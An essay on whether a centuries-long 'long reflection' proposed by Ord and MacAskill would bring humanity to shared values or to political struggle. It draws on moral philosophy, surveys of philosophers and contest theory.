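# Would a long period of moral reflection lead humanity to shared values, or to ordinary political conflict?

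## What is the long reflection, and what would count as convergence?

The long reflection is a proposed period of centuries or more in which humanity would work out what is valuable before making irreversible decisions. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. MacAskill described the idea in interviews in 2018, and Ord gave it a central place in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on the dangers that could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. The proposal is part of a wider debate about what people alive now owe to those who may live in the very distant future. Some critics suspect that a discussion on this scale would soon turn into political conflict.

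### Ord's three phases

In Ord's strategy, humanity first reaches existential security, then holds the long reflection, and only then sets about achieving its potential. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia. Existential security is a condition in which such risk "is low and stays low", a phrase that *What is existential security*, an Effective Altruism Forum commentary on Ord's book, takes as its starting point.

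In a reflection that may last for millennia, it matters a great deal whether the risk of catastrophe stays at a low level or keeps falling. In Ord's example, if the risk falls to 1 per cent per century and remains there, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead shrinks by a tenth every century (1 per cent, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on), the risks of all future centuries add up to only about 10 per cent, and the chance of surviving them all is slightly better than 90 per cent. Over a reflection of 10,000 years, the chance that a catastrophe cuts the project short is roughly 63 per cent if the risk is steady and less than 10 per cent if it shrinks.

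*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post on the idea, reproduces a passage from the book in which Ord ranks the aims of the second phase. The best outcome would be to find the true answer to which future is best, if moral questions have true answers. Failing that, he would accept the answer that people would converge to "under an ideal process of reflection". If reason can't settle some disputes, the aim becomes "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives"; a note to the passage considers deals in which different worldviews receive different galaxies. The proposal therefore allows for lasting disagreement, but it does require that the quality of people's thinking help shape whatever settlement they reach.

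### The reasons for waiting

The case for delay combines two claims: that present moral views probably contain grave errors, and that some decisions would make those errors permanent.

MacAskill supports the claim about error with historical examples. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, excerpted at length in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he pointed to Aristotle, who was highly intelligent and morally serious but thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to have good things in life. The notes that 80,000 Hours published with the interview add Immanuel Kant, an early proponent of universal democracy who also held that women had no place in civil society, that killing illegitimate children was permissible, and that the races differed in moral worth. The argument is inductive. Able and conscientious people were confident of things that now look monstrous,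 and nobody has shown why the present generation should be an exception. Philosophers call the resulting attitude moral uncertainty, in which a person spreads their confidence over several moral views and asks how to act before knowing which is right.

On this argument, they should avoid closing off options. Settling other star systems is the standard example of a decision that would do so, since colonies many light years apart would be very hard to recall or reform. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay defending Ord's idea, argues that if people had been able to leave Earth a few hundred years ago, they might have carried slavery across the galaxy, and that settlers today might carry factory farming. It also argues that people need not believe in objective moral truth to find this persuasive, because careful thought can improve a decision even when they judge it by their own standards.

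Ord estimates that humanity would lose little by delaying. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year, but the yearly loss is about one part in five billion of what humanity could ever reach. Waiting ten thousand years would therefore lose about two parts in a million, and waiting a million years about one part in five thousand. MacAskill compares the wait to the time a young person might spend thinking before choosing a career. Neither the estimate nor the comparison accounts for the people who live through the delay, who might have to give up a great deal for the sake of people in the very distant future.

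Lukas Gloor, who writes about reducing future suffering, raised a different doubt in a 2018 essay that MichaelA also excerpts. He argues that keeping options open is worth most if the people who later choose among them are thoughtful, modest and ready to change course. But a future controlled by such people has already avoided most of the ways things could go badly. Gloor expects most of the danger to come from futures in which events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control. He concludes that the value of waiting depends heavily on who is in charge when it ends, not that waiting is worthless.

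### How long, and in what conditions

Published estimates of how long the long reflection would last differ by a factor of thousands. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia entry, collects them. Ord wrote "centuries (or more)" and called it a guess. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a centre at Oxford, gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and the writer Wei Dai, who is sceptical about how the reflection would go, gives "thousands or millions". MacAskill spoke to 80,000 Hours of perhaps 10 billion people "debating and working on these issues for 10,000 years". Later that year, in Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), he said that it might be a million years. By Ord's estimate of the human species' age, 10,000 years is about 5 per cent of the time humans have existed, and a million years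 is five times that time.

MacAskill imagines the long reflection happening after extinction risk has fallen almost to zero, when people have far more intelligence and empirical knowledge than anyone has now, but before anyone starts moving to the stars or building civilisation to one particular plan. He would not commit the participants to any single moral theory or method of moral inquiry. They would pursue only improvements that nearly every view would welcome, such as better reasoning, more empathy, more time and more cooperation. Artificial intelligence could supply arguments, but people would still judge right and wrong themselves, at least for a long while. He said that simply instructing a machine to find out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He thought it very unlikely that events would really go this way.

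The proposal has since become looser. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord never meant it as an exact plan, and machine reasoning might do in a few years what would take unaided humans a thousand. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one candidate for an intermediate state of society from which an excellent future is within reach, whatever that future turns out to be. These revisions shorten the reflection or allow alternatives to it, but they do little to answer the objection, raised by Felix Stocker (2020) in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* and by the economist Robin Hanson, that making the world safe would already require irreversible decisions.

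### What there might be to agree on

Ord hedges on whether truth applies to moral questions, which philosophers have long disputed. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Anti-realism denies this and takes several forms. Error theorists hold that all claims about what is good or what people ought to do are false. Subjectivists hold that what a person ought to do depends in some way on what that person wants, or would want in better conditions. MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that he was about 50% confident in error theory, although in a seminar he would most readily defend the realist view that pain is bad and people know this by feeling it.

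The subjectivist's "better conditions" are what philosophers call idealised reflection, the thinking a person would do with full information, ample time and no errors of reasoning. The long reflection differs from this hypothetical standard because it would be a real event, with participants, budgets, institutions and presumably somebody who sets the agenda. Even if everyone alive would reach the same values under ideal conditions, which is disputed, an actual debate might not lead them there.

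The long reflection might also end too soon. While it goes on, its advocates want to prevent lock-in, a state in which one set of values or rulers can no longer be displaced. But the process is supposed to finish with humanity, in Ord's words, "committing ourselves to one vision or another", and some of the changes that follow would be irreversible by design. Because the proposal only postpones a lasting commitment, it matters a great deal how people come to make it.

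### Agreement and its causes

Convergence happens when people who start with different values come to hold the same ones, whatever the cause. Consensus exists when nearly everyone accepts the same conclusion, however they came to accept it. Consensus can occur without convergence. If one group saves more and has more children than its rivals for a thousand years, its values may become nearly universal although no one has changed their mind. People can also accept the same conclusion for the time being while their values differ. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of good health. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences will both want more of it, and they may not discover how much they disagree until medicine can cure nearly every disease.

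A compromise is an arrangement that people accept while their values still differ. MacAskill imagines one part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary human flourishing and another to pure bliss. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he also considers giving each of 10 billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade.

To judge whether the result is any good, which none of these terms covers, one needs to know whether the process was truth-tracking, meaning that it would have reached a different conclusion if a different one had been correct or better supported. A stopped clock that happens to show the right time fails this test. Anti-realists can use the test too, because "better supported" covers how well people reason from their own commitments. In *The Precipice*, Ord acknowledges that truth is only one of the things that help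 an idea spread and stick, though he thinks it counts for more where people encourage rigorous debate. MacAskill says that a good intermediate society would, among other things, structure deliberation "so that better arguments and ideas win out over time". Someone has to create that structure, since a long period of discussion does not guarantee this outcome.

A long reflection could therefore end in four ways:

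| Outcome | Values at the end | What holds it in place | Would better arguments have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by argument | The same | People find the reasons convincing | Yes |
| Agreement by victory or conformity | The same, or outwardly so | Control of force, rewards or schooling, and later habit | No, except by chance |
| Stable compromise | Different | Each side prefers the terms to a fight, or thinks them fair | In part; bargaining strength also shapes the terms |
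| Continuing conflict | Different | Nothing settled; the balance shifts with power | Only when they happen to help one side |

Real cases will mix agreement by argument with agreement by victory or conformity. A movement may win partly because it is right and partly because it has better organisers, and a belief that people first adopted under pressure may later stand up to honest examination. Still, the value of a long reflection mostly depends on which kind of agreement it produces, and this difference is also the hardest to see.

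Suppose that when the reflection begins, half of humanity believes that an animal's pain matters as much as similar pain in a human, and the other half believes that animals matter only so far as people care about them. Five centuries later, 98 per cent of people hold the second view. In one version, researchers learned a great deal about animal minds, philosophers on both sides made their best case, and the defenders of animals gave up their position because they could no longer answer the objections. In the other version, industries that depended on animals funded the institutes and schools. Scholars who disagreed struggled to get posts and learned to keep quiet, and their grandchildren grew up without ever hearing the opposing case from anyone who believed it.

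After those five centuries, a visitor to either history would find the same laws, the same survey results and very likely the same textbooks, because the winners in the second history would cite the arguments that had persuaded people in the first. Asking people whether they were sincere would not help, since by then everyone would be. The difference is that if the evidence had pointed the other way, the researchers and philosophers in the first history would have reached the opposite conclusion, while the industries in the second would still have paid for the same one. The animals could not have exposed this difference. Forethought's essay observes that chickens cannot organise, strike or speak up for themselves. A mistake about them could therefore persist without the protests that have helped to correct mistakes about human beings.

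MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view if there is one, and he says that if they didn't, he would grow more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter. This treats convergence as a kind of evidence about ethics, but it can serve as evidence only if the visitor can tell the two histories apart. The visitor might do so, for instance, by finding out whether dissent was safe, whether people changed their minds when they had nothing to gain by it, and whether communities with little contact and different rulers reached the same moral view.

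## Would careful people reach the same values if there were no politics?

Suppose the participants in the long reflection are sincere, know every relevant fact, have as much time as they like, and have nothing to gain from winning. If they still failed to agree, the cause would have to lie in ethics itself or in the way people think, rather than in propaganda, ambition or fear.

How much this would matter depends on the kind of agreement the project needs. Full agreement would mean that everyone ranks the possible futures in nearly the same order. Useful agreement would mean only that people agree on enough to rule out the worst futures and decide which irreversible steps to take, while still ranking the remaining futures differently. Many arguments against convergence count heavily against full agreement but barely count against useful agreement.

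*Science-informed normativity* (2022), a blog post, says that as knowledge grows, people will have to restate their moral values in concepts that nobody has yet. It describes a spectrum of possible outcomes. At one end, people with almost identical values restate them slightly differently and end up far apart. At the other end, people with very different values discover that they were all describing parts of the same thing. The post calls these ends "moral anti-realism" and "moral realism", although philosophers normally use these terms for views about moral truth, not predictions about where people will end up.

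### Parfit's mountain

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reasons to hope for agreement. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that religious belief had long held back the free development of moral reasoning, so non-religious ethics was "at a very early stage". Nobody could yet predict whether everyone would come to agree about ethics as people do about mathematics, so he thought it was not irrational to have high hopes. A London Review of Books review of his later book, *On What Matters*, compares ethics with the sciences and suggests that a mature theory might take generations. But philosophers in ancient Greece and China already debated how to live without relying on divine commands, so the subject may be older than Parfit allowed. Even if ethics is young, that only explains why past disagreement is weak evidence of future disagreement, and gives no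 positive reason to expect agreement.

Parfit tried to supply that reason in *On What Matters* (2011). He took three traditions that most philosophers regard as rivals. Kantians judge acts by principles that everyone could will. Rule consequentialists favour the principles whose general acceptance would have the best results. Contractualists look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

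1. The best version of Kantianism tells people to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will.
2. Everyone has reasons to want the outcomes that are best from an impartial point of view, and no competing reasons decisively outweigh them.
3. Everyone could therefore rationally will the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and these are the rule consequentialist's principles.
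4. No other principles pass this test, and it is very likely that nobody could reasonably reject the ones that do. Contractualists should accept them too.

Parfit called the result the Triple Theory, and he concluded that the three groups "are climbing the mountain on different sides".

The argument depends mostly on the second step. A parent who would save her daughter before several strangers may doubt that her reasons to want the impartially best outcome hold up as well against her reasons to save the girl as this step requires. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* objects that Parfit defends the step on grounds that many Kantians reject. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had tried something harder, to lead his opponents to utilitarianism from their own principles. Parfit shows at most that Kantians would agree with rule consequentialists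 if they adopted a principle they don't hold, for reasons they don't accept. That may be a good argument for the Triple Theory, but it does not show that the disagreement was shallow.

Baumann argues that even if Parfit's whole argument is right, Kantians and consequentialists still disagree. They could condemn exactly the same acts but explain differently why those acts are wrong. Philosophers of science face a similar problem when two incompatible theories fit all the same evidence, and some conclude that science can't tell us which theory is true.

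For a long reflection this difference might be harmless, because people can decide whether to settle a galaxy without agreeing on why. A larger problem is that the Triple Theory relies on the principles that would make things go best, but does not settle which outcomes are better, such as a galaxy full of art or a galaxy full of bliss. Two followers of Parfit could therefore disagree about the choice that the long reflection is meant to prepare. Parfit allowed for such disagreement in *Reasons and Persons*, where he wrote that part of morality may be objective while other moral questions have no true answers, and that people may never agree about those.

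### Would fully rational people want the same things?

The philosopher Michael Smith tried to show that rationality would lead people to the same values. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argues that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Fully rational people have no false beliefs, know everything relevant and deliberate well, which includes making their desires fit together. Suppose someone wants to relieve the pain of her own child and her neighbour's child, but feels nothing about a child abroad. If she deliberated well, she would look for a more general desire that makes sense of the two she has, and she may find that it also covers the child abroad.

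Smith then considers ordinary disagreements, such as when one person says there is a reason to keep a promise and another denies it. Both think they are disputing a single question. If reasons depended on each person's desires, both could be right and there would be nothing to dispute. Smith infers that claims about reasons are true only if all fully rational people would want the same thing in the same circumstances. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unpublished draft, quotes his statement that this convergence "is required for the truth of normative reason claims", along with his view that people can have some confidence that it would occur. He bases this confidence partly on experience of moral argument, which sometimes changes minds.

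The first half of this argument does not support the second. If talk about reasons presupposes convergence and fully rational people would not converge, then such talk is mistaken, as error theorists believe. Another philosopher, David Sobel, avoids this conclusion. As the draft reports, he denies that convergence is likely but still ties what people have reason to do to their idealised desires, which means that different people may have different reasons.

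Sobel's position is easier to defend. Consistency requires only that desires fit together, and many different sets of desires do. One person may care only about her descendants and another about every creature that can suffer, and both can be well informed and consistent. Smith needs a consideration that would move the first person whatever she cared about at the start, and it is hard to see how facts and consistency alone could provide one. This is a strong objection to expecting full agreement, but a much weaker one to expecting useful agreement, since both people could want to prevent a war or a collapse of the food supply.

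### Cotton-Barratt's forecast

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written widely about the long-term future, defends the "convergent morality thesis" in his post *Moral ~realism* (dated 2024 in the *Long Reflection Reading List*). The thesis is that if every possible kind of mind worked out what it would want after thinking everything through, more than a tiny fraction of them, including humans, would arrive at approximately the same aims. Cotton-Barratt gives this a probability of about 75 per cent, up from 60 per cent in a draft two years earlier, but says the figure doesn't feel robust.

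He starts from the observation that people often reach conclusions by arguments their former selves would have found persuasive. When intelligent people have thought about a subject longer than he has, he also expects to move towards their views more than they move towards his. And if he had to give someone control of the universe, he would mostly want to know whether that person would make a serious effort to work out what is right.

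Cotton-Barratt also supplies a thought experiment that cuts the other way. One society cares ultimately about paperclips and another about staples. Both might well forbid theft, because a society with secure property will produce more of whatever it wants. Their everyday moralities could look much alike until each began to turn the universe into its favourite stationery. He doubts that human morality is quite like this. Evolution may have produced moral feelings because they helped people to have more descendants, but he thinks that reflective people have already gone beyond that aim. If so, he sees three possibilities:

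| Where reflection would lead | Cotton-Barratt's probability |
|---|---|
| Each person ends up with significantly different values, and the agreement seen so far falls away | 40% |
| Many people agree, but on values peculiar to human beings | 15% |
| Many people agree on something more universal, which some alien minds would also reach | 45% |

Cotton-Barratt gives the lowest figure to agreement among humans alone because it requires human minds to be much closer to one another than to other minds. The relevant total for human reflection is 60 per cent, which covers agreement among many people who are trying to be moral, not among everybody. His headline figure of 75 per cent is higher than the 45 per cent in the table, presumably because it also counts cases in which minds that can't communicate predict one another's behaviour and settle on a shared aim as a kind of bargain. One commenter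 objected that such a bargain isn't convergence. Cotton-Barratt replied that he wasn't sure there was a clear line between the two, but if the parties keep their different values, the result is a compromise.

These probabilities are one person's judgement, and his evidence comes mostly from people who already have a lot in common. He says his intuitions are stronger for people from similar cultures. Another commenter suggested that shared assumptions, shared methods and conformity could explain the agreement he has noticed. If so, it remains unclear whether people who don't share those assumptions and methods would also agree.

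### The realist and anti-realist routes to disagreement

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are less hopeful in *Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay from August 2025. They ask how likely people are to reach "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", in which most people with power come to understand what makes a future good and are motivated to act on that understanding. These people must also want to do good, whatever it turns out to be. This requirement excludes someone who fights poverty because she thinks it is the best thing to do, but would carry on even if she learned that something else was better.

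The essay builds on a premise from an earlier one by the same group, that only a narrow range of futures would contain most of the value humanity could achieve. If that is right, people who agree on nearly everything could still make choices that, by one another's standards, lose most of that value. Moorhouse and MacAskill then argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true.

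If moral realism is true, moral truth is independent of human wishes and may turn out to be very strange. Some realists are internalists, who believe that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people might avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their own interests, much as some people dislike hearing lectures about charity. Externalists believe that a person can make the same judgement and feel no motivation, in which case everyone might discover the truth and carry on as before.

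If moral realism is false and what is good depends on what people would want after idealised reflection, the gap between morality and motivation is smaller, but each person has their own standard of what is good. These standards would match if there were one correct way to reflect, but a person who doubts that there are objective moral facts has little reason to believe in an objectively correct method of reflection. If people instead choose their own methods, they will probably reach different conclusions.

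This last step relies on what Forethought calls free parameters, questions that neither facts nor logic settle. Some are about value, such as what makes a life go well, whether anything matters apart from the lives of conscious beings, and how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. Others are about method. One person may trust strong intuitions about particular cases, while another will give up any number of intuitions for a simple theory. People must also decide how to resolve contradictions in their own desires and how far from their present values they are willing to go.

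Even people with the same moral theory can disagree about what kind of future to build. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who have both become classical utilitarians and so agree that the best future contains the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Part of their disagreement may be scientific, for example about which brains or computers can have experiences and how much energy each experience requires. Research could settle that part. But they also need to agree on which experiences are best, and some of the candidates are experiences no human has had.

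Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of them thinks a certain serene state is worth 100 units of happiness per unit of energy and a certain ecstatic state is worth 1. The other accepts the same formula but reverses the two values. If they devote a galaxy to serenity, the first sees a nearly perfect result and the second thinks 99 per cent of the possible value has been lost. If they divide the galaxy equally, each sees a result worth 50.5, about half of what was possible.

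A realist could reply that one of the two has made a mistake. On some views, the goodness of an experience is part of what it is like, so anyone who had both experiences would see which was better. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have some merit, but worry that the best experiences may be so alien that nobody could have them and remain the same person. Anti-realists might appeal instead to the states minds find most attractive, but people also value experiences that are unattractive in some ways, such as exhausting exercise or sad films. Parfit had already pointed out that quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no obvious feeling in common.

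In the comparison with walkers, two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction must still be close together, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so they may agree now only because they haven't had time to diverge. A note to the essay models reflection as Brownian motion, the random drift of a particle in a fluid, in which the expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time. If they are a mile apart after one century, they should be about ten miles apart after a hundred centuries.

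The conclusion changes if better arguments pull people even slightly towards the same values. Suppose that each walker starts from the same point on a plane and that random drift adds a variance of σ² in each direction per unit of time. The average squared distance between two walkers after time t is then 4σ²t, which grows without limit. Now suppose that reasons also draw each walker back towards the starting point, at a speed equal to k times the distance from it. The average squared distance then levels off at 2σ²/k. If the pull is weak, the walkers still end up far apart, but the average distance between them stops growing. A common starting point therefore doesn't guarantee a common destination. Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether there is any such pull.

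Sincerity weakens the realist half of the dilemma. That half mostly concerns motivation, and people who are sincere in the required sense already want to do what is right, even if it surprises them. They might still fail to discover what is right, but the main obstacle that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe would be gone, and both accept that convergence is more likely if realism is true. The anti-realist half remains, because sincerity doesn't fix free parameters.

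The participants in a long reflection would, however, be talking to one another, so they could settle some parameters by convention, as countries decide which side of the road to drive on. The agreement would be real but not truth-tracking. Some anti-realists hope instead that reflection would lead everyone to want other people to get what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that he or she will be best friends with a classmate forever.

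MacAskill once put the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at less than 1 per cent of what it might be, and after working through these arguments he puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. Much of the essay's remaining optimism comes from trade between people whose values never converge. If anti-realism is true, the case against full agreement is strong, but it does not show that useful agreement is unlikely. Rival views can share their first priorities, such as good health, and Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that these shared priorities may not run out until the world is very different from today's.

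### Who decides how to reflect?

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Moorhouse and MacAskill cite on this point, argues that a person could become wiser in many ways and that the wiser versions might disagree. This is a problem for the many people who would like to act on the values a wiser version of themselves would hold. They can't settle the disagreement by asking an idealised self, because they must first decide which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith also imagines "Galaxy Joe", an immensely enhanced version of himself. People who met such a version of themselves might see a stranger to whom they owed no loyalty.

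A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* observes that someone who plans to learn everything relevant before deciding what is good still has to choose whether to begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. Whatever comes first will affect how the person understands the rest. The same commenter compares reflection to finding the prime factors of a very large number, where the best method available may miss an important factor. Someone replies that the number has the same factors whatever method is used, so people can tell a good method from a bad one. If values are simply whatever a chosen process delivers, there is nothing to check the process against.

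Wei Dai worries that human beings are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, so more time may not be enough. Toby Ord replied that he would count fixing such flaws as part of the long reflection. This answers the objection that the proposal ignores human weakness, but it makes the assumption that participants are careful much more demanding. They would have to become better thinkers before they could trust their conclusions, and they would need some way to tell whether their thinking had improved.

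Different methods of reflection may still agree on some things. If people who had read the same books in many different orders all concluded that torture for amusement is wrong, that conclusion would deserve more trust than one reached in only one order. Carlsmith's argument weakens the idea of one authoritative answer for each person, let alone for humanity, but it allows for a smaller set of conclusions that people would reach by any of these methods.

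### Disagreement without error

The arguments so far depend heavily on the possibility that values are not objective. Isaiah Berlin, a British historian of ideas, thought that people could be right about what is valuable and still have no single best way to live. He developed this view, now called value pluralism, in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays. Liberty can conflict with equality, and justice with mercy. He found in Machiavelli a contrast between the proud civic virtues of ancient Rome and the humility of a Christian life. Both seemed to him genuine ideals, but nobody can live fully by both, and he denied that they could be measured on a common scale.

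If Berlin is right, careful people could agree on a complete list of values and on every fact, then choose different futures without anyone having made a mistake. Critics of pluralism answer that people compare conflicting values all the time. A government that locks up dangerous offenders gives up some liberty for some safety, and it can do this well or badly. Berlin could accept that such choices are sometimes clearly better or worse and still deny that a correct weighting of the values settles every case.

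Pluralism threatens the aim of committing humanity to one vision more directly than it threatens agreement in general. Berlin held that people can understand ideals they do not share, and that avoiding extremes of suffering is the first duty of public life. Sincere pluralists could therefore agree on what to prevent. They might even converge on pluralism and conclude that no one ideal should be adopted everywhere. Ways of life that can't coexist in a single city, such as those of Machiavelli's Rome and a monastery, could exist in separate star systems.

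The American political philosopher John Rawls explained lasting disagreement without taking a position on whether values are objective. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he describes the "burdens of judgement", the reasons why sincere and reasonable people reach different conclusions. The evidence on a hard question is often complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently, and they have to apply concepts whose boundaries are vague. Their life experience, which differs from person to person, also influences how they judge. Both sides often have serious moral considerations in their favour, and no society has room for every value.

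Rawls concluded that free institutions would lead to a lasting variety of religious and moral outlooks, and that only oppressive state power could keep a whole society committed to one of them. On this view, if nearly everyone agreed about the meaning of life, however much time had passed, that would be a reason to suspect coercion.

How far Rawls's conclusion applies to a long reflection depends on which burdens of judgement time would remove. Centuries of research could improve the evidence and sharpen the concepts, but people would still have different experiences of life, and these would differ even more if people came to live in very different bodies or on different worlds. However, Rawls was describing citizens of modern democracies with ordinary human abilities, and he had no evidence about people who had reasoned together for ten thousand years. He also did not think that reasonable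 people would disagree about everything, since his theory depends on their agreeing to principles of justice while their deeper outlooks differ. The burdens of judgement therefore make full agreement unlikely, but people could still reach a good deal of useful agreement.

### What professional philosophers agree on

Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which careful people reflect on their values without politics. Surveys of academic philosophers may be the closest substitute, since philosophers are trained in argument and spend years on these questions. David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice surveyed philosophers' views through PhilPapers, an online database of philosophy. In 2009 they invited 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and 931 took part. In 2020 they invited a broader group of 7,685, and 1,785 responded. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards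 each view.

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology (some acts are wrong even if they have better results) | 26% | 32% |
| Consequentialism (only results matter in the end) | 24% | 31% |
| Virtue ethics (good character comes first) | 18% | 37% |
| Moral realism | 56% | 62% |
| Moral anti-realism | 28% | 26% |

Differences between the 2009 and 2020 columns don't show that philosophers changed their minds, because the samples differ and the 2020 figures count philosophers who chose more than one theory, whereas in 2009 about a third gave some other answer. But no theory of right action attracted a majority in either year. Most of these philosophers believe there are moral truths, but they disagree about what makes an act right.

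Philosophers agree more about some practical questions than about moral theory. In 2020 about three quarters said that capital punishment is impermissible, although they held different moral theories. They were more divided about food. About 48 per cent thought it permissible to eat both animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances, 27 per cent would allow only the products, and 18 per cent would allow neither. People with rival theories can therefore reach the same verdict, as we would expect from Parfit's argument, but they do not do so on every question with large stakes.

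A survey can't show how well people reached their views. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested one aspect of this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They compared 324 philosophers with 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside academic life. Each participant judged a series of imaginary cases whose order varied at random. In a typical pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can save them by diverting it towards one person in the first case, or by pushing a man into its path in the second. A careful judge should give the same answers whichever case comes first. The order influenced the philosophers about as much as it influenced everyone else.

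The order of the questions also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The philosophers seem to have adjusted this principle to fit verdicts that the order had helped to produce. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested several hundred philosophers and a comparison group of other academics. They asked some participants to pause and consider different versions of each case before answering. The order effects were no smaller among these participants, or among philosophers who called themselves experts on the problem or said they already had a stable opinion about it.

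These experiments give some support to the worry that what people learn first will affect what they conclude after reflection. But they measured single answers to an online questionnaire, and the enforced pause was short. Participants could not discuss the cases, learn about the effect and then revise their answers together. People whose answers are unstable after a few minutes may reach stable ones after ten years of criticism. Philosophers also chose the cases because intuitions about them conflict, so the experiments provide little evidence about how firmly people believe that slavery is wrong.

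The surveys are no better as a guide to centuries of work. They were taken eleven years apart, about a thousandth of the 10,000 years that MacAskill once suggested for such reflection. Most of the respondents worked in English-speaking universities, so a common education may partly explain their agreement. Their disagreements are also hard to interpret, because even this small and unusually reflective group has jobs, reputations and schools of thought to protect. Philosophers seldom build careers by publishing the conclusion that a rival was right, and graduate students often learn their subject from people with a position to defend.

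## Why might a long reflection turn into a struggle for power?

A faction that lost the final argument of a long reflection could lose its influence over everything humanity did afterwards, whereas a philosopher who loses an argument at a university loses only some standing. (A faction is a group whose members take their positions partly out of loyalty and act together to gain influence.) Sincere schools of thought would therefore have reason to organise, raise money and place allies in useful posts, and people with no interest in ethics would have reason to join them. Most critics of the proposal accept that the participants might start out honest, but doubt that they could safely rely on argument alone.

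### How the size of the prize affects the contest

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described a contest in which rivals spend resources to win a prize. Nobody gets their spending back, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent. Luis Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the example of two political parties that buy advertising to win office. In a long reflection, factions might spend money on research institutes, schools and newspapers.

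Suppose two factions each value victory at V. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y), so its expected gain is Vx/(x + y) − x. Spending one more unit raises its expected winnings by about Vy/(x + y)², so it keeps spending until that amount falls to 1. Because the factions are alike, they spend the same amount. Setting y equal to x gives V/(4x) = 1, so each spends V/4.

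With n equal factions, each spends V(n − 1)/n² and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. For a prize worth 100, the results are:

| Factions | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Two factions would do better to spend nothing and toss a coin, since each could then expect to gain 50. Neither can safely cut back, though. If they agree to spend only 10 each, both can expect to gain 40, but a faction that secretly spends about 22 can expect about 47.

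A larger prize also attracts more contenders. In Corchón's model, groups can either enter the contest or do productive work, and they keep entering until they would gain no more from the contest than from the work. If the prize is worth 10,000 times what a group could earn from honest research, the simplest version of the model gives 100 contenders, who together spend the equivalent of 99 per cent of the prize. Even with only two factions, control of the distant future might be worth far more than four times everything that either of them owns. Each would then own less than V/4, and the model implies that each would spend all it had.

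In this basic model, who is right has no effect on who wins. Each faction's chance of winning is proportional to how much it values the prize, so a faction that cares three times as much as its rival wins three times out of four. A faction that cares more than about 2.4 times as much would even prefer the contest to a coin toss that takes no effort. The most zealous participants might therefore welcome a struggle that everyone else wanted to avoid.

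Good arguments could change this. In one variant, a contender starts with an advantage, such as might come from having a better case. If that advantage would give it a 90 per cent chance of winning when both sides spend equally, each side spends only 0.09V, and the favoured side still wins 90 per cent of the time. A public that cares about reasons therefore reduces spending and makes the better case more likely to win. In another variant, extra spending has less effect on the result, and total spending falls in proportion. Paul Christiano's idea of decoupling, or keeping the outcome of deliberation independent of who wins the competition for wealth and power, would be meant to have the same effect.

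Some of what factions spend competing for power may do good. Economists usually treat a fight over a monopoly as waste, but they may want to encourage a contest for a research prize, because the losers' work can still be useful. Similarly, a faction that pays for careful studies of animal minds produces evidence its opponents can use, while paying to keep those opponents out of universities produces none.

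Experiments suggest that groups compete harder than theory predicts. Everyone in a faction enjoys its victory, but each member would rather leave the effort to others, which could weaken the contest between factions. If each unit of effort is as hard to give as the last, the theory implies that a million members who value victory equally will together spend no more effort than one of them would alone. But Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), in *Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game*, found that groups spent substantially more than individuals did, and that both spent more than the theory predicts. Groups spent even more when their members could punish one another. Churches and political parties have many ways to punish members who don't do their share.

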